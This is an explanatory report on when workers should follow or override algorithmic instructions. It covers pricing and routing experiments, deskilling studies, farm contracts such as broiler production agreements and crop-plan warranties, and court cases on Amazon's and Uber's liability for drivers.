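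People do not always step in where the program is weakest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations. But it also describes child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who tended to depart from the risk score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

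These studies mostly measure ordinary errors, such as a bad price, a late case or an unsuitable hire. They are good evidence that routine overrides often do harm, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters, in which one good override may prevent more harm than hundreds of bad ones cause.

### Allowing only some overrides

Suppose a program issues 1,000 routes and 50 of them are wrong. Following a wrong route costs $400, and leaving a right one costs $70. Drivers who may leave any route avoid 30 of the wrong ones but leave 200 of the right ones. If drivers may leave a route only when they report a hazard that the program has no data on, such as a flood, they avoid 25 of the wrong routes and leave 40 of the right ones.

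| Rule (invented numbers) | Wrong routes followed | Right routes left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always obey | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Depart freely | 20 | 200 | $22,000 |
| Depart only for a reported hazard | 25 | 40 | $12,800 |

Full freedom does worse than obedience here because only 30 of the 230 overrides (13%) are right. A right override gains $400 and a wrong one loses $70, so about 15% would have to be right to break even. Under the hazard rule, 38% are right. The rule prevents 160 bad overrides and only five good ones, and it would still do better than obedience if checking the reports cost $7,000.

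The share of overrides that must be right to break even falls as the possible damage grows. If a wrong route costs $50,000, overrides are worth allowing even if only about 0.14% of them are right. A company may therefore do well to let drivers stop for danger even if they are nearly always mistaken.

Sanctions also discourage poorly justified overrides, since few drivers will pay $200 to act on a hunch. But they deter good overrides too when most of the harm from following the instruction would fall on someone else, as with the flooded track.

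At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software set prices and managers could override them with deeper discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments, which three of the four authors ran as Zalando employees. In the first, the company blocked only the overrides that its forecasts ranked in the worse half, and profit on the affected products rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because some of these products, as a group, would otherwise have made a loss.

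In the second experiment, Zalando blocked all overrides on a random selection of products from its whole range, and profit did not change significantly. Splitting the overrides by forecast quality explained why. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, though that gain was not statistically significant. The managers knew about fashion trends that were hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the software could vary it.

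Zalando's filter would be dangerous on the mudflats because it relied on the software's forecasts to decide which overrides were good. A routing program with no tide data would rate turning back as a bad decision. A safety filter needs to take into account the kind of reason a person gives, as the BIMCO clause does with its exception for reasonable grounds.

Companies can also ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a given period. The best strategy is to use one only if the gain is greater than the value of saving it for later. Suppose the caseworker has one override left for today and tomorrow, and tomorrow it is equally likely to gain nothing or $40. Saving it is worth $20 on average, so the caseworker should use it today only for a gain of more than $20.

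How often the caseworker overrides depends on how unequal the gains are. Making every gain ten times larger would not change the frequency, because the value of waiting would also rise tenfold. The caseworker should use overrides early and routinely if the gains are all similar, but wait for the largest ones if a few are enormous. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could also explain that.

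Rationing departures from the instruction may work well for prices or routine assignments. It handles danger poorly, because a driver who has used up the week's detours by Thursday may still come to a flooded road on Friday.

### Losing skill and local knowledge

People who always follow instructions may slowly lose the ability to notice when one is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing skills caused by less independent practice. The same could happen to a farmer who has followed a model's spraying dates for ten years. People who never try an alternative also don't find out whether it would have worked.

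There is little direct evidence of deskilling, and the best comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured deskilling directly. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using software that highlights possible growths. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. But the study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

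A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they used it, but the improvement did not clearly last.

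The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling, because it is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The two studies counted different kinds of growth. In both, the software only pointed things out and the doctors decided what to do. People who have to obey get less practice at judging for themselves, so they might lose skill faster, but neither study can confirm that.

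Requiring people to obey instructions can also destroy knowledge that nobody has written down. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) analyses thousands of routes that Amazon drivers took. The drivers tended to group their stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised way, rather than simply minimising travel time. Adding rules based on this habit made predictions of new routes more accurate. This shows that the drivers' departures from the fastest routes were not random, though it does not prove that their routes were better.

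*Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) studies log transport planners who follow unwritten rules about things like weather and which resources can work together. The paper treats differences between the computed plan and the one people carry out as data for improving the program. Sun and colleagues used workers' departures from instructions in a similar way at Alibaba. If everyone has to follow the plan, these differences disappear, and the company loses a cheap way to find its program's mistakes.

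Amazon may soon give up some of that information in its warehouses. *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a summary of a Business Insider report, says that managers have been overriding or avoiding software that moves workers around the building, and that the company plans stricter enforcement. Some of those managers are probably wrong, but unless Amazon records their objections, it will find it harder to tell which ones were right.

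## Who carries a farm's loss when the plan was followed

Farmers often have information about their land or animals that a company's program lacks, and some sign contracts that discourage them from acting on it. If they follow the company's plan and the harvest is still bad, the loss usually falls on whoever owns the crops or animals, unless the contract shifts it. Lawyers use the term *risk of loss* for who bears the cost when goods, crops or animals perish or fall short and nobody has broken the contract. American farm contracts divide this risk in very different ways.

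### Raising a company's chickens

American poultry companies commonly pay farmers, known as growers, to raise broilers (chickens kept for meat). Under one 2010 contract form, titled *Broiler Production Contract*, the company owns the chickens, feed and medication throughout and decides when the birds arrive and leave. The grower supplies labour, materials and utilities and "will implement Company's recommended best animal management practices", including those for lighting, watering, ventilation and bedding. The grower must therefore follow these practices even though the contract calls them "recommended".

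If an Act of God (a natural event that nobody could have prevented) kills the birds, the company pays the grower for the time the birds spent in the grower's houses. For example, if a grower expected $12,000 for a six-week flock and a tornado killed it after three weeks, the company would owe about $6,000 and lose its birds and feed. The grower would lose the other $6,000 and have damaged buildings to repair.

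The form has no rule for birds that die because the grower used a ventilation setting the company recommended. The company would lose the birds, since it owns them, and the grower would probably lose some pay. The grower could argue that the contract required the setting. The company could reply that the contract also calls for "reasonable best efforts" from both sides, and that a careful grower would have noticed the birds overheating.

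The disclaimer doesn't settle this argument, because it covers property and products, and a ventilation setting is neither. Under the disclaimer, the company gives no warranty, or promise of quality, on products that it delivers or recommends but did not make. A grower who buys a recommended fan that fails would therefore have to seek compensation from the fan's manufacturer, unless a court refused to enforce the disclaimer.

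The form leaves pay to a separate schedule. *Farming Without Farmers* (Miller, 2018) describes pay that depends on the ratio of feed to the chickens' weight at slaughter. Many companies also rank growers against each other, paying more to those who do better than the group and less to those who do worse. Suppose the base rate is 6 cents a pound and one grower's costs are half a cent a pound above average. If the company deducts the difference, the grower's pay for 200,000 pounds of chicken falls from $12,000 to $11,000.

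Ranking protects growers from mistakes that affect all of them. If the company tells everyone to keep the houses too warm, every flock suffers, the ranking hardly changes, and the company bears most of the cost of the wasted feed. But if a program sets the wrong temperature for one house, that grower falls behind the others and loses pay. Software that tailors its instructions to each house could therefore leave individual growers paying for more of its mistakes.

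The US Department of Agriculture published a rule in January 2025 that would stop companies from cutting a grower's pay because of a low ranking. In the example, the grower would keep the full $12,000. The rule would also require companies to compare growers fairly, and it would presume a violation if payments based on ranking exceeded a threshold. It does not address the duty to implement recommendations.

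The department has delayed the rule's effective date from 1 July 2026 to 31 December 2027 while it decides what to do with the rule. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), about 2,700 of the more than 2,800 comments opposed the delay, although some 2,600 were form letters. Opponents said that unpredictable pay would drive more growers out of business in the meantime. The department cited encouragement from Congress and its own estimate that the rule would have significant costs and no benefits it could quantify. Commenters replied that growers would gain benefits that are hard to quantify, such as a more certain minimum income. A 2023 court settlement already requires one large company, Cargill, to limit performance pay and stop reducing base pay.

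The contract form shows how a farm instruction becomes binding. It does not mention software, so it is not evidence that the instructions came from software. The grower's duty would be the same, though, if the company took its recommendations from a computer model.

### Warranties for following a crop plan

Farmers who grow corn or soybeans for the open market own the crop, so they bear the loss from a bad harvest. A *crop-plan warranty* covers a small part of that loss if they bought a supplier's recommended products and used them as instructed. Growers Edge, a company that runs these warranties for farm suppliers, says they cover over a million acres in the United States. The supplier chooses the products, the benchmark yield and the payout, and the farmer commits to following the plan until harvest.

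Co-Alliance, a farm-supply cooperative, offered such a warranty for 2023–24. To qualify for payment, farmers had to buy recommended seed and either fungicide or a mix of fungicide and nutrients, apply them as Co-Alliance recommended, and hold crop insurance on the same land.

The cooperative's corn example sets a target of 195 bushels an acre, which is 105% of the benchmark. The farmer gets $20 an acre if the harvest is 80–89% of the target, and $10 an acre if it is at least 90% but still below the target. If the benchmark is the farm's own yield history, as in Growers Edge's simpler version, the farm's normal yield is about 186 bushels an acre.

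At 85% of the target, the farm harvests about 166 bushels an acre. Assuming corn sells for $4 a bushel, the farmer earns $117 an acre less than the target would have brought and $80 less than in a normal year. The payment of $20 an acre covers 17% of the shortfall from the target and 25% of the shortfall from a normal year. On 250 acres, the farmer receives $5,000 towards a loss of about $20,000 compared with a normal year.

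| Harvest per acre | Share of the 195-bushel target | Warranty payment | Revenue compared with the target | Revenue compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190 bushels | 97% | $10 | $20 less | $17 more |
| 180 bushels | 92% | $10 | $60 less | $23 less |
| 166 bushels | 85% | $20 | $117 less | $80 less |
| 150 bushels | 77% | None listed | $180 less | $143 less |

A farmer who harvests 190 bushels gets $10 even though the harvest was better than usual, because the payment depends on whether the products delivered the promised improvement. It may be fairer to compare the payment with what the farmer spent on the products than with the full value of the lost corn.

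The warranty pays nothing for the worst harvests. Crop insurance is supposed to cover those, and acres that receive an insurance payment cannot also receive a warranty payment. But a harvest may be too low for the warranty and too high for insurance. If the farm's policy starts paying at yields below 75% of normal, that means below about 139 bushels. The lowest harvest for which Co-Alliance lists a payment is 156 bushels, so a farmer who followed the plan and harvested 150 would collect from neither.

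Departing from the plan costs the farmer little. If a farmer has a 10% chance of the $20 payment and a 30% chance of the $10 one, the warranty is worth an average of $5 an acre. The farmer gives up only that amount by skipping a July fungicide that they think would do no good. The farmer also bears nearly all the loss from a bad decision, unlike the van driver, who would pay for only a small part of the damage on a flooded track. Both facts make it easier for the farmer to use their own judgement.

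Software mostly handles the paperwork in Co-Alliance's scheme. Farmers deal with an agronomy specialist, and Growers Edge's web app identifies the fields and collects the yields. An earlier guarantee came closer to requiring farmers to follow software's instructions. AgriTechTomorrow's *GROWMARK and Growers Edge Partner to Develop Yield Guarantee Program for Farmers* (2019) describes a scheme based partly on an AI platform called the Growers Analytic Prediction System. Farmers had to test their soil in a grid, vary their fertiliser rates across each field, and follow farm-specific recommendations on nutrients, herbicides and fungicides. It is unclear from the announcement whether the AI platform wrote those recommendations or only helped to work out what the companies could safely guarantee.

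### Bayer's outcome-based pricing

In 2019 the seed and pesticide company Bayer ran a pilot in the United States that tied the price of its products to the harvest. Bayer predicted a field's yield using its own research and the farm's records on FieldView, Bayer's data platform. Bayer refunded part of the price if the harvest fell short of the prediction, and the farmer paid Bayer an agreed share of the extra income if the harvest beat it. Bayer's crop science president, Liam Condon, called this "a fair deal", according to Agri Marketing's *Bayer to Introduce "Outcome Pricing" Model*.

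Sam Eathington, the chief science officer of the Bayer subsidiary behind FieldView, explained the scheme to Unglesbee in *Q&A With Bayer on Outcome-Based Pricing*. A field that normally yields 200 bushels an acre might be predicted to yield 205 if the farmer planted the seed that Bayer's program picked. For fungicide, Bayer had farmers leave a strip unsprayed and compared it with the rest of the field. This is a better test than a predicted yield because the weather and the farmer's other choices affect both parts of the field about equally.

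Critics said the pilot took decisions away from farmers. In *Big Ag Eyes Cut of Farmers' Profits in New Pricing Program*, a newsletter article for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Kelloway (2020) reported that Bayer required participants to follow its software's prescriptions. Bayer representatives reportedly said they needed this to separate the effect of the products from everything else a farmer does. Kelloway objected that the requirement would discourage farmers from trying new methods.

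Eathington denied that Bayer would ever "mandate" farming practices. He said Bayer would recommend them and leave the farmer a choice, "but it's a financial choice". If Bayer thought a seed did better without ploughing and the farmer insisted on ploughing, Bayer would adjust the predicted yield to account for it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kelloway was describing the pilot and Eathington was answering a question about future agreements. Eathington also said that farmers in the seed pilot could use competitors' fungicides and herbicides, so any instructions they had to follow did not cover everything they sprayed.

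Eathington described a choice in which farmers who plough accept a lower guarantee, which need not be a penalty. If leaving the soil unploughed adds five bushels, a farmer who ploughs will probably harvest less, so a lower guarantee is reasonable. It would also lower the yield at which Bayer starts to take a share. But Bayer predicts the yield and earns more if its prediction is too low. If a field should yield 205 bushels an acre but Bayer predicts 200 and takes half the extra income, an ordinary harvest costs the farmer $10 an acre with corn at $4 a bushel. Maurice Stucke, a law professor, raised this worry with Kelloway, who noted that farmers could not inspect the algorithm.

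Bayer would also have had good evidence of any departure from the plan. Only farmers who used FieldView could take part, according to Farmers Weekly's *How farmers may benefit from new way of paying for pesticides*, and the software can record which product a farmer applied, where and when, and the wind and temperature at the time. The same record could support a farmer's claim to a refund.

Bayer reported results from the first pilot the next year, according to Farmers Guardian's *Bayer reveals results from first 'outcome-based pricing' pilot*, but it is unclear what happened to the scheme after that. Bayer still required FieldView for other offers. Plume (2022) reported for Reuters that farmers had to enrol in it to join ForGround, a programme that records practices such as planting cover crops. Of the contracts described here, the pilot came closest to a binding instruction from software,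 because Bayer's models both recommended products and predicted the yield that determined the final price.

### When the recommended spray is illegal

Some losses come from breaking the law. Pohl (2025), in *Mitigating Legal Risks from Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Precision Agriculture*, considers orchard software that recommends a pesticide at a concentration the regulations forbid. Pohl, a lawyer who advises technology companies, thinks the farmer would probably bear the burden under existing law, but calls this area of law "nascent and largely untested".

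Pesticide law mainly regulates the person who sprays. In the United States, it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, no matter who suggested it. A farmer who pays a fine might try to recover the money from the tool supplier, and the software contract would help determine whether the farmer succeeds. Pohl advises suppliers not to overstate their products' accuracy and recommends contracts that clearly assign liability for errors to one side. Because suppliers usually write these contracts, they will probably assign most of the liability to the farmer.

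A contract can also give the farmer conflicting duties. The broiler form requires the grower to implement the company's recommendations and to obey all applicable laws, including those on poultry litter. Courts generally do not enforce promises to break the law, so a grower could refuse an illegal recommendation, but only after recognising that it was illegal. A farmer who mixes a pesticide by hand has the label in front of them, but may never look at the rate if a program sends it straight to the sprayer.

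The Farm Tech Act of 2023, a bill in Congress that never left committee, would have created a certification scheme for AI software used in farming. To be certified, software would have had to meet accuracy standards and comply with federal and state requirements for tasks such as applying pesticides.

### How much farmers still decide

Miller spent six months working on two farms that raised chickens for one of the largest American poultry companies. Miller thought the work had come to require less skill, which reduced the farmers' autonomy and eroded the close knowledge of animals that good husbandry needs. Miller attributes the farmers' compliance partly to the contract and partly to ambiguous supervision by the company. The farmers also played "games" at work, which showed both resistance and acceptance. Two farms cannot represent an industry, and six months is a short time to observe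 a loss of skill, but few researchers have had such close access.

The evidence on crop farmers is about software that they mostly choose to use. For *In pursuit of responsible innovation for precision agriculture technologies*, Gardezi, Adereti and colleagues (2022) held focus groups and ran a survey in Vermont and South Dakota. They found that decision software changes how farmers acquire knowledge and distributes its benefits and burdens unevenly. They also point out that many firms build detailed models for large corn and soybean farms, but very few do so for small specialty crops. An instruction to a fruit grower may therefore be based on much less evidence than one to a corn grower, even if both are stated just as confidently.

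Stone (2022), in *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy*, argues that many large commercial farms have bought their decisions from outsiders for decades, so they may have little autonomy left for software to take. Stone worries more about smallholders, who often make decisions with their neighbours, while software addresses each farmer separately. Stone admits this is speculative, because there has been little research on the effects.

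A group of trials in Kenya gives some reason to doubt that tailored instructions should be binding. Innovations for Poverty Action's *What Works to Strengthen Climate Resilience for Smallholder Farmers?* (2026) reports that advice based on photographs of a farmer's own crops did not produce significantly better results than generic advice. Farmers who read and engaged with the messages did better with either kind. That doesn't mean forcing farmers to follow the advice would help, since diligent farmers are probably more likely to read it.

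### Do smallholders have to follow the app?

DigiFarm, a service from the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, offers farmers loans, supplies, lessons and a buyer for their crops. GRAIN's *Digital control* (2021), a report by a non-profit that supports small farmers, claims that users of such platforms must follow a chatbot's advice to qualify for crop insurance. ETC Group's *Did you know that the digitalization of agriculture could affect farmers' rights?* (2021) repeats the claim, citing GRAIN.

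GRAIN cites no contract or insurance policy. Its closest evidence is a quotation from Wilson Kibet, a farmer who took out a DigiFarm loan and "followed all the training lessons", including advice not to plant beans between rows of maize. The quotation comes from a Reuters story, which The Star also published as *Credit from Safaricom's farming app sows seeds of change in Kenya* (2020). The quotation shows that Kibet took the advice, but not that his insurance depended on it.

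DigiFarm's rules give the claim little support. Safaricom says the loan comes with mandatory insurance. To qualify for the loan, a farmer must accept the terms and have a contract with DigiFarm to grow a particular crop. Safaricom's *Terms and Conditions for DigiFarm Loan* (2021) do tell farmers to "follow all instructions", but the clause is about using the loan service, not about farming. The insurer's policy could still contain conditions on how farmers treat their crops, so GRAIN may be right, but its evidence does not establish this.

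There is better evidence that a farmer's conduct can affect credit. DigiFarm farmers can raise their loan limit by repaying on time and continuing to use Safaricom's services, which range from farming lessons to phone credit. This rewards farmers for taking the lessons, whether or not they follow the advice. A Nigerian bank described in GIZ's *From Risk to Growth* gives better loan terms to farmers who complete a course in financial skills.

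Other lenders look at what happens in the field. Stone describes an Indian project that used farmers' crop photographs to advise them and to assess their creditworthiness. In Nigeria, the company AgroMall developed a credit score that counts whether farmers have adopted particular farming practices, according to CGAP's *For AgroMall, Extending Credit to Women Requires First Convincing Men*. AgroMall wanted to help women who had no land to offer as security, and its pilot offered loans to all participating women, whatever their risk. But if lenders later used such a score to refuse loans, a farmer who ignored the recommended practices could be unable to buy seed for the next season.

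DigiFarm can also influence how people farm without making its advice binding, because it lends supplies in stages. A sunflower loan of 17,000 shillings, for example, covers planting, two rounds of weeding, harvesting and winnowing. The crop insurance covers natural calamities, and Safaricom's examples include drought and excessive rain but not bad advice. A farmer who follows a lesson and loses the crop for an uninsured reason still owes the loan. Paying late adds 15% of the outstanding balance to the debt, and defaulting puts the farmer on a credit blacklist that most Kenyan lenders use.

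## Control and responsibility for injuries in delivery and ride-hailing

A driver who follows a bad route or drives badly can injure a stranger, whereas a farmer who follows a bad plan mostly loses their own money. In American courts, whether the injured person can collect from the company behind the app often depends on how much the company controls the driver's work.

### What courts mean by control

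An *independent contractor* promises a result and chooses how to achieve it, while an employee also takes orders about the method. Suppose a shop pays a courier to get a parcel across town by noon. If the courier chooses the vehicle and the route, the shop is usually not liable for the courier's careless driving. If the shop supplies the van, sets the route and checks the courier's speed, it also controls the method and may have to pay when the courier hits someone.

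*Plaintiff's Motion for Directed Verdict on Agency* (Yarborough, Applegate and Heaton, 2023) sets out South Carolina's version of the test for a trial against Amazon. The court asks whether the company had the *right* to control how the driver worked, even if it seldom used that right. It looks at direct evidence of control, who supplied the equipment, how the company paid and who could fire the worker. A contract that calls the worker an independent contractor does not decide the question. The company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the driver broke its rules, such as a ban on using a phone at the wheel, as long as the driver was still doing the job.

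The usual justification for holding a company responsible when it directs how people work is that it can make the work safer and profits from the way it is done. If a small intermediary firm always shielded the company from liability, the company would have less reason to take care, and victims would often have to sue a firm that could not pay. According to Super Lawyers' *Who Controls the Driver?*, lawyers in a Georgia case sued Amazon partly because they expected the delivery firm to have limited insurance. McPeak (2024) argues in *The Gig Is Rigged* that Amazon's delivery programmes shift risk onto workers and small firms in this way, and cites a press count of more than 60 serious crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors between 2015 and 2019, ten of them fatal. The true number is probably higher, because public records often do not show the link to Amazon.

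A company can also be negligent itself, for example by training drivers badly. That claim does not require the driver to be its employee.

A company's rules about routes or uniforms can help to prove that it controls a driver, and so can make it liable for careless driving that had nothing to do with those rules. An instruction might also cause a crash directly, by sending a van somewhere dangerous, but that is a separate claim that needs its own proof.

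### Are Amazon's routes orders or suggestions?

The Amazon policies that Bloomberg saw in 2021 required drivers to follow the delivery app's instructions. Amazon (2024) used milder language in a letter to Senator Chris Murphy, who had asked why it would not bargain with drivers' unions when it controlled matters such as routes. Amazon replied that its technology designs "suggested routes", that the delivery firms hire and manage their own employees, and that more than 90% of drivers finish earlier than planned.

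Witnesses at the South Carolina trial described a stricter arrangement. According to Yarborough and colleagues, the driver, Kevin Blekicki, testified that Amazon set the routes and required drivers to follow them. Kelvin Buggs, who owned the delivery firm, said he could divide a route between drivers but could not change it, and Amazon's representative, P.J. Bongiorni, agreed. Bongiorni denied that Amazon controlled the drivers' means and methods, but accepted that they had to follow certain "requirements that lead to that outcome". This summary comes from lawyers arguing against Amazon, though they add that Amazon's lawyers chose not to cross-examine Blekicki or Buggs.

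The accounts may partly describe different things. The testimony concerned a 2021 crash, and Amazon may have loosened its rules before it wrote to Murphy. Drivers may also be free to reorder their stops, as Amazon says, but have no say over which addresses they visit or how many parcels they carry.

Under the control test, Amazon's right to enforce a route counts even if it rarely does so, so calling the route "suggested" does not decide the legal question. Amazon can also change its policies on its own, which makes it harder to argue that the driver has a right to a freedom it allows today.

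### Scores, cameras and removal

Yarborough and colleagues summarise Bongiorni's testimony that one app let Amazon see whether each driver followed the route and kept the expected pace, and another detected phone use. Amazon sorted infractions into three tiers and could bar a driver from delivering its parcels. Bongiorni said it would do so only for "egregious conduct". Buggs gave the example of a driver whom Amazon removed for running over a dog on a rural dirt road.

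Amazon scores the delivery firms too. Johnathon Ervin, whose firm was at the centre of the labour-board case, testified that Amazon paid less per package if it rated the firm "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus", Eidelson reports. In 2023 Amazon also cut the firm's rate because too few of its drivers were obeying the uniform rules. According to SupplyChainBrain, Amazon can terminate firms that score badly and charge cancellation fees that it sets itself. Firms pass this pressure on to their drivers. In a page of *Amazon requirements*, one firm tells its drivers to reach 99% both for scanning parcels and for contacting customers when the app prompts them.

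Many of these terms let a firm choose whether its drivers must follow a prompt, but the firm gets a lower score and perhaps less money if they ignore it. These terms can still be good evidence of control, because a company can direct people through pay as well as through orders.

Cameras in the vans watch for speeding, missed stop signs, distraction and tailgating. They upload footage automatically when they detect an incident, according to *Amazon Delivery Accident Lawsuit*, a page by Sweeney Merrigan, a law firm that has sued Amazon. Amazon told Murphy that since it introduced the cameras, collision rates had fallen by nearly 40%, speeding by 83% and distracted driving by 89%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Some drivers told Eidelson that the cameras had recorded yawning or drinking water as infractions. Amazon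 says drivers can dispute mistakes.

Under the control test, the cameras could increase what a company pays for injuries even if they prevent crashes, because they also help claimants prove control. Suppose a company's contractors cause 100 crashes a year, each causing $1 million of harm, and courts hold the company liable for a fifth of them. It pays $20 million. Cameras reduce the crashes to 60, but courts now find control in half of those, so the company pays $30 million. That is $10 million more than before, although the cameras prevented $40 million of harm.

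A rule that made the company liable for every crash, regardless of how much it controlled the driver, would remove this problem. In the example, cameras would cut the company's bill from $100 million to $60 million. Amazon installed cameras under the existing rules, so liability is not its only concern. Timothy Lytton, a law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts*, points out that companies like Amazon and Uber build their brands on consistent service, which requires control over the drivers who deal with customers.

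### What juries and an arbitrator decided

Four large awards show how differently control can enter a case:

| Case | What the driver did | Award | What happened to the question of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw, South Carolina, 2023 | Hit a motorcyclist | $44.6 million | The jury found that Amazon controlled essential parts of the work |
| Bradfield, Georgia, 2024 | Ran over a child on an electric bike | $16.2 million, then a settlement | The jury found enough control to make Amazon answer for the driver's 10% of the fault |
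| Carnwath, Massachusetts, 2026 | Crossed the centre line, allegedly asleep | $56 million | Amazon accepted liability before trial, so the jury did not decide it |
| Uber arbitration, California, 2026 | Left two passengers beside a freeway | $40 million to a dead passenger's parents | The arbitrator held Uber vicariously liable |

The South Carolina award included $30 million in punitive damages. Yarborough and colleagues had asked the judge for a *directed verdict*, a ruling that the evidence allowed only one answer on control. Despite extensive evidence of apps, uniforms and scorecards, the judge refused and left the question to the jury, which decided it against Amazon.

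In Bradfield, a driver stopped his or her van to let children cross, then hit an eight-year-old while pulling away. Crisco (2024), in *$16.2M Verdict Wraps Trial Against Amazon Logistics Over Delivery Van Crash*, reports that the jury put 85% of the fault on Amazon for negligent training, 10% on the driver and 5% on a neighbour who was supposed to be watching the child. The jury also found that Amazon had enough control over the delivery firm to be liable for the driver's share.

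The 85% therefore reflects Amazon's own negligence, not how much it controlled the driver. Of the verdict of about $16.2 million, roughly $13.8 million was for Amazon's own negligence and $1.6 million for the driver's. The remaining $0.8 million was the neighbour's share, which reduced the award. Amazon would still have been liable for most of the damages if the jury had found that it had no control over the driver.

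The amount Amazon finally paid is not public. ABA Journal reports that the parties signed a confidential *high-low agreement* before trial, which sets a minimum and maximum payment whatever the jury decides, and that the case then settled.

Michael Goldberg, who represented the child's father, says that "technology can have just as much control over a worker as a manager" and gives the example of an app that grades driving. According to ABA Journal, Goldberg believes the route-management apps were enough to prove liability. But Crisco reports that he also told the jury Amazon controlled nearly everything about the delivery firm, from wages to delivery procedures. The verdict does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors, or whether the apps alone would have been enough.

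The Carnwath case provides even less guidance on control, because the jury had to decide only how much Amazon should pay. Malcolm Carnwath was 77 when an Amazon-branded van hit his car head-on in New Hampshire in November 2024, leaving him with a brain injury and an amputated leg. Amazon disputed its responsibility for the driver through much of the case. About a week before trial, it accepted liability "in order to simplify the trial and conserve judicial resources", according to Simpson (2026), in *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash*. Carnwath's lawyers asked for $300 million, and Amazon argued for no more than $37 million.

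Siegel (2026) reports in *$56M Amazon Crash Verdict Beats $20M Settlement Offer* that one of those lawyers, Tucker Merrigan, hopes others will cite Amazon's concession in their own cases. They can certainly use it to bargain. But Amazon accepted liability "in this case" and gave convenience as its reason, so a court could easily treat the concession as limited to that lawsuit. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid a ruling on control, or to keep evidence about control away from the jury. According to Sweeney Merrigan, Carnwath's law firm, the two sides had argued over whether the cameras' drowsy-driving alerts were relevant. With interest, the judgment comes to about $64.3 million.

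### Uber and Proposition 22

In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, which classifies drivers for Uber and other platforms as independent contractors. The platforms wrote the measure and spent more than $200 million promoting it. Uber has since argued that the law also protects it from liability when a driver is negligent.

Richard Stone, a retired judge acting as arbitrator, rejected that argument in a case that became public in September 2026. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*, reports that a driver, Vu Tran, picked up Emily Normandin-Parker and a friend from a bar in August 2023. When the friend was sick in the car, Tran stopped on the small triangle of road beside a freeway exit. Normandin-Parker, who was drunk, walked into traffic and died. Stone awarded each of her parents $20 million and the friend $300,000.

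Uber argued that the usual rule for contractors should protect it because Proposition 22 makes its drivers contractors. The arbitrator replied that voters had decided only that drivers would not get the benefits and protections of employees. The main materials sent to voters did not mention the platforms' liability. The arbitrator's reading is plausible, because a worker's status can differ between employment law and injury law. But a court could also reason that when voters made drivers contractors, they accepted the usual consequences of that status, whether or not the campaign mentioned them.

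The decision came from a private arbitration, so it does not bind courts. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator also rejected Uber's argument that it was only a technology platform connecting riders with independent drivers. Uber says the ruling is wrong and that the company gives drivers guidance on avoiding unsafe drop-off locations. The arbitrator thought Tran had acted in "a fit of anger", and neither report suggests that the app told Tran to stop there.

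### Has an instruction caused a crash?

None of these four awards was based on a finding that an instruction from the app caused a driver to crash. Evidence at the South Carolina trial suggested that the driver had been watching pornography on a phone, and Carnwath's lawyers said the driver had fallen asleep.

Advocate Magazine's *Getting beyond the small, underinsured delivery contractor* reports that in Bradfield, Goldberg's side also blamed Amazon's expectations about how many parcels drivers could deliver and how quickly. A program that gives drivers too many stops might cause careless driving even if none of its instructions is dangerous on its own. But the jury assigned Amazon 85% of the responsibility for negligent training, so the verdict does not establish that Amazon's delivery targets caused the crash.

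In October 2021, Kassahun Altaye was hauling a trailer between Amazon warehouses, using Amazon's Relay app for navigation. Altaye testified that the app directed a U-turn on a dark rural road near Las Vegas, Nevada. Altaye made the turn even though the trucking company that employed Altaye prohibited U-turns. The trailer blocked both lanes, and a motorist hit it and was severely injured. This account comes from the motorist's lawyers, in Panish Shea Ravipudi's *Summary Judgment Denied; Judge Orders Trial on Amazon’s “Relay” Trucking Program* (2025).

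Amazon asked for *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial, arguing that it could not be responsible for Relay drivers. The judge refused because the evidence about Amazon's control raised questions for a jury. That ruling did not decide whether the app gave the instruction or whether the instruction caused the crash. Altaye has an obvious reason to blame the app, so a record of what the app displayed would be more useful than anyone's memory. The court scheduled a trial for May 2026, and it is unclear how the case ended.

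Another lawsuit, over a crash involving the delivery firm Harper Logistics, alleges that Amazon manages the firm from outside. PYMNTS's *Latest Amazon Driver Lawsuit Eyes Algorithms to Assign Fault* describes the suit as an attempt to use Amazon's algorithms to assign blame.

Blaming a bad instruction can also weaken a claim against the company, because a company is normally vicariously liable for a crash only if the driver was negligent. If any careful driver would have followed the app, Altaye was not negligent and Amazon is not vicariously liable. The injured motorist would then have to prove that Amazon itself was careless in designing or issuing the route, which would depend largely on what Amazon knew about its software.

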